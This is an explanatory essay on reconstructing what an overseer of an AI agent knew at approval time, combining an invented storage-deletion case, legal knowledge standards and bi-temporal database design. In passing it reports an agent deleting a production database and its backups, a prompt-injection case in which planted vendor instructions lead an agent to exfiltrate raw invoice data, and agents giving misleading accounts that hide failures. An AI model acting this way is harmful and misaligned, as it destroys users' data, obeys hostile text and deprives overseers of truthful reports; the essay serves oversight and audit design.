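# Reconstructing What an Overseer Knew at Decision Time from Bi-temporal Audit Records

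## What has to be reconstructed, and why an ordinary log does not show it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as changing files, running commands or sending payments, and works out many of those steps itself. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so organisations that run agents usually appoint an overseer, a person or AI monitor with the task and the power to approve, stop or correct an agent's action. An oversight decision is the overseer's approval, refusal, escalation or failure to act at an identifiable moment, called the decision time. If the action turns out to have done damage, people will question the decision. Judging it fairly depends on what the overseer knew at decision time, but most systems do not keep records that would show this.

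*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to assign people to it, and those people need enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. In practice, the overseer is very often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents ask their own users for approval while they run, so the same person is trying to get a job done and to oversee the agent doing it. The overseer can also be a program. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a program called a classifier allows or blocks some of the agent's actions without asking anyone.

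Incident investigators look for causes. To help them, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Boards, regulators, auditors and courts may need to establish whether a human was able to intervene, as Janssen (2026) writes in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. An employer needs to know much the same when deciding whether to discipline the person who clicked "approve".

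Regulation adds to the demand. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao also observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim.

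### A deletion on 3 March

A company keeps an inventory of its storage volumes, which are sections of disk space that a computer treats as separate drives. From 1 March, the inventory lists one volume as "scratch", meaning it holds temporary files that nobody needs to keep. On 3 March, staff move customer data onto it. The same day, an agent asks for permission to delete the volume.

| Time on 3 March | Event |
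|---|---|
| 12:00 | Customer data arrives on the volume. Nobody enters this in the inventory. |
| 14:15 | The approval system produces the overseer's screen, which describes the volume as "scratch". |
| 14:20 | The inventory records the customer data and gives 14:00 as the time of the move. |
| 14:30 | The overseer approves the deletion, still looking at the screen from 14:15. |
| 16:00 | A correction to the inventory puts the arrival of the customer data at 12:00. |

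The case is invented, but agents have done similar things. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, a coding agent deleted a rental management platform's whole production database and all its backups in April 2026, causing a 30-hour outage. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), Crane, who had been using the agent, says this was possible because the hosting platform let a single call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. Nobody asked a human anything, so that incident has no approval to judge, whereas the invented case of 3 March does.

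### Four questions about 14:30

The question "Did the overseer know that the volume held customer data?" combines four questions, each with its own answer.

The volume held customer data at 14:30 and had done so since 12:00. This is the best account available after the 16:00 correction, and a further correction could change it.

**What did the database hold at 14:30?** The inventory had an entry, recorded at 14:20, that correctly listed customer data on the volume but gave its arrival time as 14:00 instead of 12:00. The error makes little difference to the deletion itself, but it can matter a good deal when a reviewer judges other people's conduct, such as whether a routine check at 13:00 should have caught the problem. Based on the 14:20 entry, there was nothing to catch, but the correction recorded at 16:00 shows that the data was already there.

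The screen showed the volume as "Scratch". The approval system had built the screen five minutes before the inventory changed, and the screen matched the inventory at that point. The label was already wrong, because the data had been on the volume for over two hours.

Time stamps cannot show what the overseer had taken in. The overseer may have read "scratch" and believed it, or may have clicked without reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The overseer may also have known that the screen was wrong, because a colleague had mentioned the move over lunch.

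Some experimental evidence shows how much reviewers can miss of what is on their screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers acted as reviewers for an agent, each deciding on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and scored 57% on comprehension. Another group saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of what the agent had done, which together contained the facts they needed. They took more than twice as long over a typical decision (39 seconds against 16) and scored 77% on comprehension, but still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. The scenarios were staged and each screen design was tested on only 20 unpaid volunteers, so the percentages can't be assumed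 to hold for professional overseers. The results are still enough to show that a reviewer can't be presumed to know everything that was on the screen.

The four answers also implicate different people. Whoever moved the data without recording it is answerable for a late inventory entry, and the designers of the approval system are answerable for a stale screen. The overseer is answerable if the right information was on the screen or if a careful person would have looked for it. On 3 March the inventory was late and the screen was stale, and a reviewer who treats the four questions as one will miss both problems. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes that mistake easier to make.

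### The agent's information is a separate matter

Much of the writing on this subject asks about the agent instead of the overseer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) asks what an agent believed when it made a given decision. A tianpan.co blog essay, *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks*, asks the same about an agent that issued a refund it should not have. These are good questions, but the answers may not show what the overseer knew. Suppose the agent listed the files on the volume before it asked for permission, and the listing included customer records. That information was then in the agent's input but not on the overseer's screen. A reviewer who finds the listing in the agent's trace (the step-by-step record of its run) might conclude that "the system knew", but the listing is not evidence that the overseer did.

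The main example in Hossain and colleagues' paper involves a gap of this kind. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The request is unsafe because of what happened several steps earlier, which the conventional prompt leaves out.

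A reviewer also cannot fill the gap by asking the agent what it told the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures.

### Why a table of current values fails

The database usually cannot show what it held at 14:30. Böhlen, Dignös and colleagues note in *Temporal Data Management* that database systems are still largely designed to process the current state of whatever they describe. In a table designed this way, an update replaces the old value. After 16:00 on 3 March, the inventory has one line for the volume, which lists it as customer data since 12:00. Updates have overwritten the earlier label, "scratch", and the start time of 14:00 that the inventory showed from 14:20 to 16:00.

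The one surviving line is worse than a gap because it misleads the reviewer. Next to an approval at 14:30, it suggests that the overseer approved deleting a volume that the inventory had listed as customer data for two and a half hours, when the inventory had listed it that way for only ten minutes. The refund case on tianpan.co has the same problem. The customer had moved to a cheaper plan two weeks before the refund, and at some point the agent's memory store replaced the old plan with the new one. Nobody can now tell whether the agent acted before or after that update. The agent's trace may show which memory entry the agent read, but it doesn't show what the entry contained at the time.

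One time stamp per line would not fix this. As *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* explains, a single time axis cannot distinguish a change in the world after a decision from a later correction of the record. In both cases, a reader sees one statement replaced by another. The 14:20 entry on 3 March reports a change in the world, though it gives the wrong hour, while the 16:00 entry only corrects a mistake about an earlier event.

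Database designers therefore keep two times for each statement. Valid time is the period during which the statement was true in the world, and recorded time is the period during which the database held it as current. A bi-temporal record stores both and never overwrites old entries, so a query can still return the inventory as it stood at 14:30. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a paper on a database for AI systems, illustrates the difference with two questions: what was true in 2019, and what the system would have returned in March, before it received a later restatement. The paper says an organisation needs the March answer when it has to explain a past decision.

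Even a perfect bi-temporal inventory is not quite enough to reconstruct what the overseer knew on 3 March. It returns "customer data" for 14:30, but the screen showed "scratch".

### Why an action log fails

The other usual record is a log of what the agent did and who allowed it. An entry for 3 March might read "14:30, delete volume, approved". *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) criticises such logs using the example of an entry that reads "Alice approved". The entry does not identify what she approved, the steps that led up to it or the version of the policy that her approval covered. The paper argues that such logs keep the outcome but may lose the evidence the reviewer looked at.

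They also explain why agents have made the problem worse. In the past, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the credential used to carry it out, which tied the approval to the act. Now the agent may hold the credential while the human looks at the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without the human's approval.

Claude Code provides a real example of an approval log. For each permission decision, Anthropic's documentation lists a timestamp, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. An optional setting adds details such as the command itself. None of the listed fields records the screen that the user saw. The source "config" covers decisions that the software made without prompting the user, whether under a saved rule, on a classifier's verdict or under a permission that the user gave earlier in the session, and it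 does not show which of these applied. An "accept" may therefore come from the user's approval of a different request. Anthropic built this detailed log for monitoring usage. A reviewer of the 3 March deletion could get the command and the minute from it, but would still have to guess whether the word "scratch" was on the screen.

Janssen makes the general point that a record can be used to answer a question of fact only if it contains what the answer depends on. Whether a human could have intervened depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to do so, and a bare list of actions includes neither. Making the log tamper-evident does not add the missing information. Janssen argues from cases and has planned an experiment with expert panels but has not yet reported results. A point this narrow probably does not need an experiment, though one could show how often real logs lack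 this information.

Who writes the log also matters. Zhao notes that agents often record their own approvals, and gives a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under the user's account, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the binding permissions, has no permission on file for that email. Zhao concludes that the agent's entry is evidence only that the interface logged a confirmation. The records cannot show what the approver understood, even if all of them survive.

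*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, calls for a fuller record of each human decision that includes the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. For the deletion on 3 March, such an entry would have preserved the word "scratch" next to the approval at 14:30. An investigator would still need other evidence to establish whether the overseer read it.

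## Choosing the standard: what the law asks about knowledge at the time

Whether the overseer read the word "scratch" matters a great deal under some legal standards and hardly at all under others. The same is true of the inventory entry recorded at 14:20 on 3 March, ten minutes before the approval, which showed customer data on the volume. If the overseer is answerable only for what they actually knew, the entry is irrelevant unless they saw it. If they are answerable for what a careful person would have checked, it may decide the case. A reviewer has to choose the standard before opening the records because they already know that the customer data is gone, and if they read the entry first, they can pick whichever standard gives the result they prefer.

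Laws that require companies to keep logs, such as the EU AI Act, specify which records must exist but not which standard of knowledge a reviewer should apply. The reviewer still has to decide whose knowledge matters, at what time, and how hard that person had to look for information.

### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is what the overseer knew. A reviewer might prove it with a message in which the overseer mentions the move, or infer it from what the overseer did next. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the overseer as knowing because a reasonable person in that position would have found it out. Lawyers usually signal it with the words "should have known".

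Some laws consider both what a person knew and what they should have known. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on defective products, gives an injured person three years to sue. The three years start on the day the person became aware, or should reasonably have become aware, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. US courts often treat it as equivalent to actual knowledge, since otherwise people could escape liability by taking care not to find out. Unlike constructive knowledge, it requires suspicion. A wilfully blind overseer suspects that the label is wrong and approves quickly to avoid learning more, while a careless one never wonders whether it is right. Proving wilful blindness takes evidence of both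 the suspicion and the avoidance. The times in an inventory can't show suspicion, but a chat message at 14:25 saying "that one might be live, but I'm not going to look" could show both.

### Negligence: what a careful person would have checked

A person is negligent if they cause harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to put this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge.

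In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* and five others broke loose from a Manhattan pier. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for having nobody on board.

Hand answered with three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B < PL, that is, if the burden of the precautions is less than the expected loss. Hand said that P varies with place and time, since a barge is more likely to break loose when a storm threatens or in a crowded harbour where barges are constantly being moved. This harbour was very busy with wartime traffic, the January days were short, and it was reasonable to expect that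 someone would work carelessly. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether the same applied at night, when the custom of the harbour might settle the matter.

We can apply the formula to the deletion using invented figures. Suppose that refreshing and rereading the approval screen costs €5 of the overseer's time, that losing a volume of live data costs €200,000, and that a careful person at 14:30 would have put the chance of a wrong "scratch" label at 1 in 10,000.

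- PL = 0.0001 × €200,000 = €20
- B = €5

The check costs less than the expected loss (PL), so skipping it is negligent. If the chance of a wrong label were 1 in 100,000, PL would be €2 and approving without a refresh would be reasonable.

The value of a refresh also depends on how many of the wrong labels it exposes. If staff are so slow to update the inventory that a refresh would expose only half of them, it prevents only half of the expected loss and is worth €10. That is still more than €5, but by a smaller margin.

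Hindsight can bias the estimate of P. A reviewer who knows that the label was wrong may inadvertently treat P as 1, which raises PL to €200,000 and makes almost any precaution look compulsory. A better estimate of P is the share of past "scratch" labels that had turned out to be wrong, calculated using only entries that the database had recorded by 14:30 on 3 March. Later entries would include errors that nobody had discovered by then.

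Hand also considered what difference the attendant would have made aboard the barge. Two men from a tug had checked the mooring lines shortly before the barges broke loose, and Hand saw no reason to think they would have listened if the attendant had protested, so his presence would not have kept the barge at the pier. But he could have kept it from sinking, because he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs that had pumps. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

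For the deletion, the equivalent question is what a refresh would have shown. It would still have shown "scratch" at 14:16, but "customer data" at 14:30. A table of current values can't be used to determine either result reliably, because it doesn't show when the inventory changed.

### Judging a decision on the facts the person had

A negligence standard can take into account facts that the overseer never saw. US constitutional law on police use of force stays closer to what the decision-maker knew. That law doesn't apply to approving a deletion, but a company could borrow its approach for internal reviews, and the courts have thought hard about timing.

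In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, went into a shop for orange juice to counter an insulin reaction. He saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and ignored explanations of his condition. His injuries included a broken foot. The police let him go once Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

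In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court set the test for excessive force during an arrest or stop. Courts must consider how things would have looked to a reasonable officer who was there, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The Court did not decide whether the force used on Graham was reasonable, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply the test. Its comparison with mistaken arrests shows that a bad outcome is not enough to prove a violation, since police who have good grounds for an arrest do not violate the Constitution just because they arrest the wrong person.

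The officer's motives do not count either. According to training material from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, Connor may honestly have believed that Graham was a shoplifter, but this is irrelevant because the test is whether a reasonable officer could have believed it. A court still considers how a reasonable officer would have acted on what the actual officer knew. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) describes the relevant circumstances "as then known to the officer".

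*Barnes* is mainly about how far back those facts may reach. Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired twice into the car, killing him. The lower courts looked only at the two seconds between the jump and the first shot, because a regional rule confined them to the moment of the threat.

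All nine justices rejected the rule. They accepted that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but said that earlier events can change how a reasonable officer would understand it. They pointed to a previous case in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. He had just led them on a five-minute chase, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. Someone who looked only at the moment of the shooting might think the danger had passed.

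An overseer's case would work the same way. A colleague's lunchtime remark about moving customer data would count, and so would a warning from the previous month that approval screens go out of date. The reviewer can go back as far as the facts are useful but must stop at 14:30.

In *Barnes*, the justices did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, in that case Felix's jump onto the doorsill, counts against them. The overseer on 3 March approved from a screen that was 15 minutes old. If the overseer had opened it at 14:15 and left it there, they had helped to create the risk of acting on stale information. A company that uses the police standard for its own reviews should say in advance whether it will hold this against an overseer.

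### Decisions that belong to an institution

A court reviewing a public body's decision usually relies on the body's file instead of one official's memory. In 1967 a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who decides such applications, refused in a brief letter. He reconsidered and refused again, saying he could not find enough need for the bank. An appeal court thought his explanation was inadequate and ordered a new trial with fresh evidence.

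In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order. The Court said review should focus on the record that already existed, "not some new record made initially in the reviewing court". If the Comptroller's reasons were unclear, he could explain them in a written statement or in testimony. If the record did not support his finding, the application would go back to him for a new decision.

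The U.S. Supreme Court had set a limit on later explanations thirty years earlier, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates US securities markets, had approved a company's reorganisation. The company's managers had bought shares while the plans were under discussion, and the Commission would not let them exchange those shares on the same terms as everyone else. It said that it was applying principles the courts had already established, but the justices found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then defended its order with a different argument, drawn from its own experience of reorganisations. The Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when making it.

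A public body that oversees AI agents would therefore want its officials to record their reasons as they decide. Suppose an official allows a deletion at 14:30 and gives the reason as "listed as scratch". They can later explain how they used that label. But if they argue in June that the deletion was harmless because a copy existed elsewhere, they are giving a new justification, even if the copy did exist.

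One problem with the institutional approach is that a file can contain things the official never opened. At 14:30 the company's inventory listed customer data, while the overseer's screen still showed "scratch". If the company had been a public agency, the parties could have argued over whether the inventory belonged to the file for this decision. *Camp* and *Chenery* do not settle that question, so the agency would be wise to define the file before any dispute.

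Company directors raise a different problem, because they never hear about most of what their company does. A board that hears nothing could always plead ignorance. The courts of Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, have limited that excuse.

The leading case, *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), concerned a healthcare company whose payments to doctors and others had led to indictments and large settlements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1963 a Delaware court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. The *Caremark* judge held that directors must still try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for getting information to them.

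To win, the shareholders would have had to show that the directors knew or should have known of violations, that they made no good-faith effort to stop them, and that losses followed. If the directors did not know, only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would have been enough. The judge found essentially no evidence of such a failure, and the huge cost to the company did not change his view. He similarly said that when a board does consider a decision, courts should examine how the directors reached it, not whether it was wise.

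A board can therefore escape liability even if its reporting system misses something serious. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to comply with US bank secrecy law. The shareholders accepted that the directors neither knew nor should have known of the violations, but argued that the board had no proper controls. They lost because the board had set up a substantial compliance programme.

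A board with no system at all is in a weaker position. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. A shareholder obtained company records, including board minutes, and used them to allege that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, audits and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court rejected this argument because those facts showed at most that managers were following the rules, and food safety was critical to a company that made little besides ice cream. It let the case proceed but did not find the directors liable, because nobody had yet proved the allegations.

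The evidence in such a case covers months or years. The reviewer needs to know what reporting arrangements existed, when they began and what information reached the board through them. The absence of a subject from the minutes can count as evidence if the minutes would normally cover it.

One stale screen on 3 March falls far short of this kind of failure. The directors would face more legal risk if the company's business depended on agents that could delete customer data and the board had never arranged to receive any report on how staff supervised those agents.

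### Product liability: what anyone could have discovered

The EU's new product liability directive concerns the liability of the company that made the agent or the approval software, rather than that of the overseer. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that anybody knew of the defect or was careless.

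A manufacturer has a defence to liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own engineers were honestly unaware of the defect is not enough. The relevant time is when the product went onto the market or into service, or the period during which it stayed under the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply software updates, so a company that keeps updating an agent may have to keep up with new research on the agent's faults. Member states may keep existing laws that rule out this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if they can justify them in the public interest.

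The rules on evidence give companies a reason to keep good records. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective.

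The disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not cover records that the company never made. Another presumption may help the claimant in that case. The court must presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes an injured customer even if a third party's act, such as an overseer at another company clicking "approve", contributed to the damage. Compensation may be reduced if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was at fault.

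The company that lost the volume on 3 March would get nothing under these rules, because they compensate only natural persons and cover lost data only if it was not used for professional purposes. A customer whose private photographs were on the volume might have a claim against the maker of the agent or of the approval system. The company's billing records about that customer would probably not qualify. A stale screen could help show that the approval system was defective, since courts must consider whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so.

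### Why the accounting rule gives a different answer

Companies issue their accounts some time after the balance-sheet date, and accountants have a long-standing rule for information that arrives in between. A reviewer might be tempted to borrow it. *AS 2801*, an auditing standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, explains the rule.

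Suppose a customer owes the company money on the balance-sheet date and goes bankrupt before the accounts come out. If the customer's finances had been deteriorating for some time, the bankruptcy is evidence that the debt was already doubtful on that date, and the company must change its figures. If a fire after that date ruined the customer, the cause of the loss did not yet exist on the balance-sheet date, so the figures stay as they are, though the company may still have to mention the loss in the accounts. IAS 10, the international accounting standard on the subject, makes the same distinction, calling the first kind of event "adjusting" and the second "non-adjusting".

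This rule is about what was true on the balance-sheet date, whether or not anyone at the company knew then that the customer was in trouble. Under the PCAOB standard, managers should use all the information that becomes available before they issue the accounts, because the aim is to describe the company's position as accurately as possible.

As in the case of the customer's long decline, the correction entered at 16:00 on 3 March is later evidence of something that was already true at 14:30. A reviewer should use it to establish what was on the volume, but not to judge whether the overseer acted properly, because nobody could have read it at 14:30. Applying the accounting rule to the overseer would hold them responsible for knowing information that was entered an hour and a half later.

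In bi-temporal terms, the cutoff for the accounts is the balance-sheet date for valid time and the date the company issues them for recorded time. For the overseer, both cutoffs are 14:30.

### The same approval under two standards

| Standard | Whose knowledge counts | As of when | What the reviewer needs from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the overseer's position | While there was still time to take the precaution | What a check would have shown, and how likely an error looked |
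| Police use of force | The real officer's facts, with a reasonable officer's judgement | The moment of the act, with earlier events as context | What the overseer had seen and heard by 14:30 |
| Review of a US agency | The agency's, as its file and stated reasons show | When it decided | What the file contained and what reason the official gave |
| Directors' duty of oversight | The board's | The months or years before the loss | Whether a reporting system existed and what reached the board |
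| EU product liability defence | Nobody's in particular: the objective state of science and technology | Market launch or first use, or while the manufacturer kept control | Whether anyone could have discovered the defect by then |
| Accounting for later events | Nobody's: what matters is what was true | The balance-sheet date, using evidence up to the issue of the accounts | What was on the volume at 14:30, according to everything recorded since |

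Suppose the company has adopted the police standard for its disciplinary reviews. The reviewer starts with the screen from 14:15, which showed "scratch", and looks for anything else the overseer had learned before 14:30. If nobody had mentioned the move and nothing suggested that the screen might be out of date, a reasonable overseer could have approved the deletion. The reviewer ignores the 14:20 entry because the overseer never saw it. The case is harder if the screen showed when the system had produced it. The overseer could then see that the description was 15 minutes old, and the reviewer would have to decide whether a reasonable person would have refreshed the screen before deleting anything.

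Under negligence, the 14:20 entry becomes central. A refresh at 14:30 would have shown customer data and, on the invented figures, would have cost €5 to prevent an expected loss of at least €10. The overseer was careless even if they sincerely believed that the volume was scratch. If they had approved at 14:18, skipping the refresh would have been just as careless, but it would not have caused the loss, because the inventory was still wrong then. If the approval system offered no way to refresh the screen, finding out the volume's current contents by other means could easily have taken an hour and cost more than €20. In that case the overseer would not be negligent under the formula, and the reviewer should look instead at whoever designed the system.

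## Storing each fact with two times

Under the negligence standard, the verdict on the overseer depended on what a refresh would have shown at 14:18 and at 14:30. A reviewer can look this up months later if the inventory is bi-temporal, meaning that it stores a valid time and a recorded time for each fact. Database researchers developed the method in the 1980s for staff lists and salaries, and it works almost unchanged for storage volumes.

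### Four kinds of table

An early version of this approach appeared in Ben-Zvi's doctoral thesis, *The Time Relational Model* (1982), which gave every row five time stamps. *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) describes what each one records. Two record when the fact became true and when the database registered this. Two more record when the fact stopped being true and when the database registered that. The fifth records when someone withdrew the row, which then stays in the database but no longer counts as current.

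Other researchers proposed other schemes, some with one time and some with two. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) classified databases by whether they can return to what they held earlier and whether they can describe the past of the world. A database can have either ability, both or neither. The table below uses the names "snapshot" and "bi-temporal", which became common later, for what they called "static" and "temporal".

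| Type | Times it keeps | What it holds about the volume after 16:00 on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Neither | Customer data |
| Rollback | Recorded time | The inventory showed "scratch" until 14:20 and "customer data" after that |
| Historical | Valid time | The volume was scratch until 12:00 and has held customer data since |
| Bi-temporal | Both | Both histories, including the mistaken arrival time of 14:00 |

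A rollback table cannot record the 16:00 correction, which concerns only the past. A historical table has the right arrival time but not the two wrong versions that came before it. The company's ordinary inventory is a snapshot table. Its one line includes the words "since 12:00", but Snodgrass and Ahn would call that a user-defined time, a date that the database stores like any other value and does not use to track anything.

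Their example is a list of university staff. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the database did not record the promotion until 15 December. Tom joined the faculty on 5 December. A query for Merrie's rank when Tom arrived returns "associate" if run against the database as it stood on 10 December, and "full" if run against the database as it stood on 20 December. A historical table would return only "full" and would not show that the database had been wrong for two weeks.

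### Names for the two times

Product manuals and research papers use many names for the same two times. Researchers tried to settle the vocabulary in the early 1990s, by e-mail and at a workshop. Jensen, Clifford and colleagues (1993) recommended "valid time" and "transaction time" in *Proposed Temporal Database Concepts*. They rejected "registration time", partly because its abbreviation would have clashed with the letter theorists use for a table. They also rejected "historical" as a name for tables that keep only valid time, because such tables can contain facts about the future. More than two dozen researchers put their names to a later version, *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (1998).

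Not everyone adopted the consensus. The slide deck *Temporal Databases* (2019), which is about the PostgreSQL database, and a 2023 webinar by the software firm JUXT both include tables that translate between the competing names. The people listed include Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, the database theorists Date, Darwen and Lorentzos, and Tom Johnston, who wrote a book on bi-temporal data. SQL:2011 is the 2011 edition of the standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases. DB2 is IBM's database, and Kafka is a system that passes messages between programs.

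| Used by | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Zvi | Effective time | Registration time |
| Snodgrass, and the glossaries | Valid time | Transaction time |
| SQL:2011 | Application time | System time |
| DB2 | Business time | System time |
| Fowler | Actual time | Record time |
| Date, Darwen and Lorentzos | Stated time | Logged time |
| Johnston | Effective time or state time | Assertion time |
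| Kafka | Event time | Ingestion time |

The same column name can mean different things. Some authors use "transaction time" for the instant a row entered the database, whereas Jensen and Snodgrass use it for the whole period from then until someone withdrew the row. The difference matters to a reviewer because knowing that a row entered the inventory on 1 March does not show whether it was still current at 14:30 on 3 March. Johnston later separated the time when someone asserts a fact from the time when it physically enters the database. A reviewer should find out what the software writes in an exported column called "effective" or "system" before relying on it.

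### Five rows for 3 March

In a bi-temporal table, each row consists of a fact and two intervals. Both intervals are half-open, so [12:00, 14:00) includes 12:00 but not 14:00. One interval can therefore end exactly where the next begins. If both included the boundary, a query for that instant would return two labels.

The inventory has five rows for the volume. Clock times refer to 3 March, and ∞ marks an interval with no known end.

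| Row | Contents | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scratch | [1 March, ∞) | [1 March, 14:20) |
| 2 | Scratch | [1 March, 14:00) | [14:20, 16:00) |
| 3 | Customer data | [14:00, ∞) | [14:20, 16:00) |
| 4 | Scratch | [1 March, 12:00) | [16:00, ∞) |
| 5 | Customer data | [12:00, ∞) | [16:00, ∞) |

Until 14:20 the table had only row 1, with both intervals open. The 14:20 update ended row 1's recorded time and added rows 2 and 3, which divide the valid time at 14:00. The 16:00 correction ended the recorded time of rows 2 and 3 and added rows 4 and 5, which divide the valid time at 12:00. Neither the update nor the correction changed the contents or valid time of an existing row. The table leaves out the deletion. If the inventory had recorded it, another update would have ended the valid time of the customer data, but the answers below would be the same.

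An as-of query takes a valid time *v* and a recorded time *r*, and returns every fact whose two intervals contain them:

Q(*v*, *r*) = { fact : valid start ≤ *v* < valid end, and recorded start ≤ *r* < recorded end }

Jensen and Snodgrass build this query from two operators, one that selects by valid time and one that selects by recorded time. Applying them in either order gives the same result. On the five rows, the query gives these answers:

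| Valid time *v* | Recorded time *r* | Row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 14:30 | 3 | Customer data |
| 14:30 | 14:15 | 1 | Scratch |
| 13:00 | 14:30 | 2 | Scratch |
| 13:00 | Today | 5 | Customer data |

The first line is what a refresh would have shown the overseer at approval. With *r* set to 14:18 instead, the query returns row 1, so a refresh then would still have shown "scratch". The second line matches the overseer's actual screen.

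The last two lines concern the routine check at 13:00. To judge the person who ran the check, *r* should be the time that person acted, but neither line uses that time. Setting both times to 13:00 returns row 1, "scratch".

The table can be drawn as a chart, with recorded time running from left to right and valid time from bottom to top. Each row covers a rectangle, and a query finds the rectangle that contains a given point. From 1 March onwards, the five rectangles cover the chart without gaps or overlaps. The company can test the data by checking for both, since a query for a point in a gap would return no answer and a query for a point in an overlap would return two.

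The approval is also a fact, with a valid time of 14:30 and a recorded time that would be 15:00 if the software logged it half an hour late. The reviewer has to set *r* in the inventory query to the approval's valid time. Using 15:00 would include any inventory entries recorded in the half hour after the overseer clicked, which the overseer could not have seen when approving.

Jensen and Snodgrass make a similar point about a university promotion, which involves several dates, including those of the department head's, dean's and president's approvals. They argue that asking for "the" valid time makes little sense until someone has specified the fact. The department head's approval is one fact and the professorship is another, each with its own valid time and recorded time.

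### Changes, corrections and late news

Rows 2 and 3 came from a change in the world, and rows 4 and 5 came from correcting a mistake. To see what an entry changed, a reviewer can run the same query with *r* set just before and just after the entry, and look for the valid times at which the answer differs. For an update that staff enter the moment something happens, the answer differs only from that moment on. For the 16:00 correction, it differs only between 12:00 and 14:00, which had already passed.

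The 14:20 update changed the answer for 14:30 and, because staff had entered it late, also for the twenty minutes from 14:00 to 14:20. Late updates and corrections both change the record of the past, so the intervals alone do not always distinguish them. The replaced row often helps to tell them apart. Row 1 had no end time, and nobody had claimed that the volume would stay scratch, so the update only ended an assumption. Somebody had entered row 2's end time of 14:00, and the correction contradicted it.

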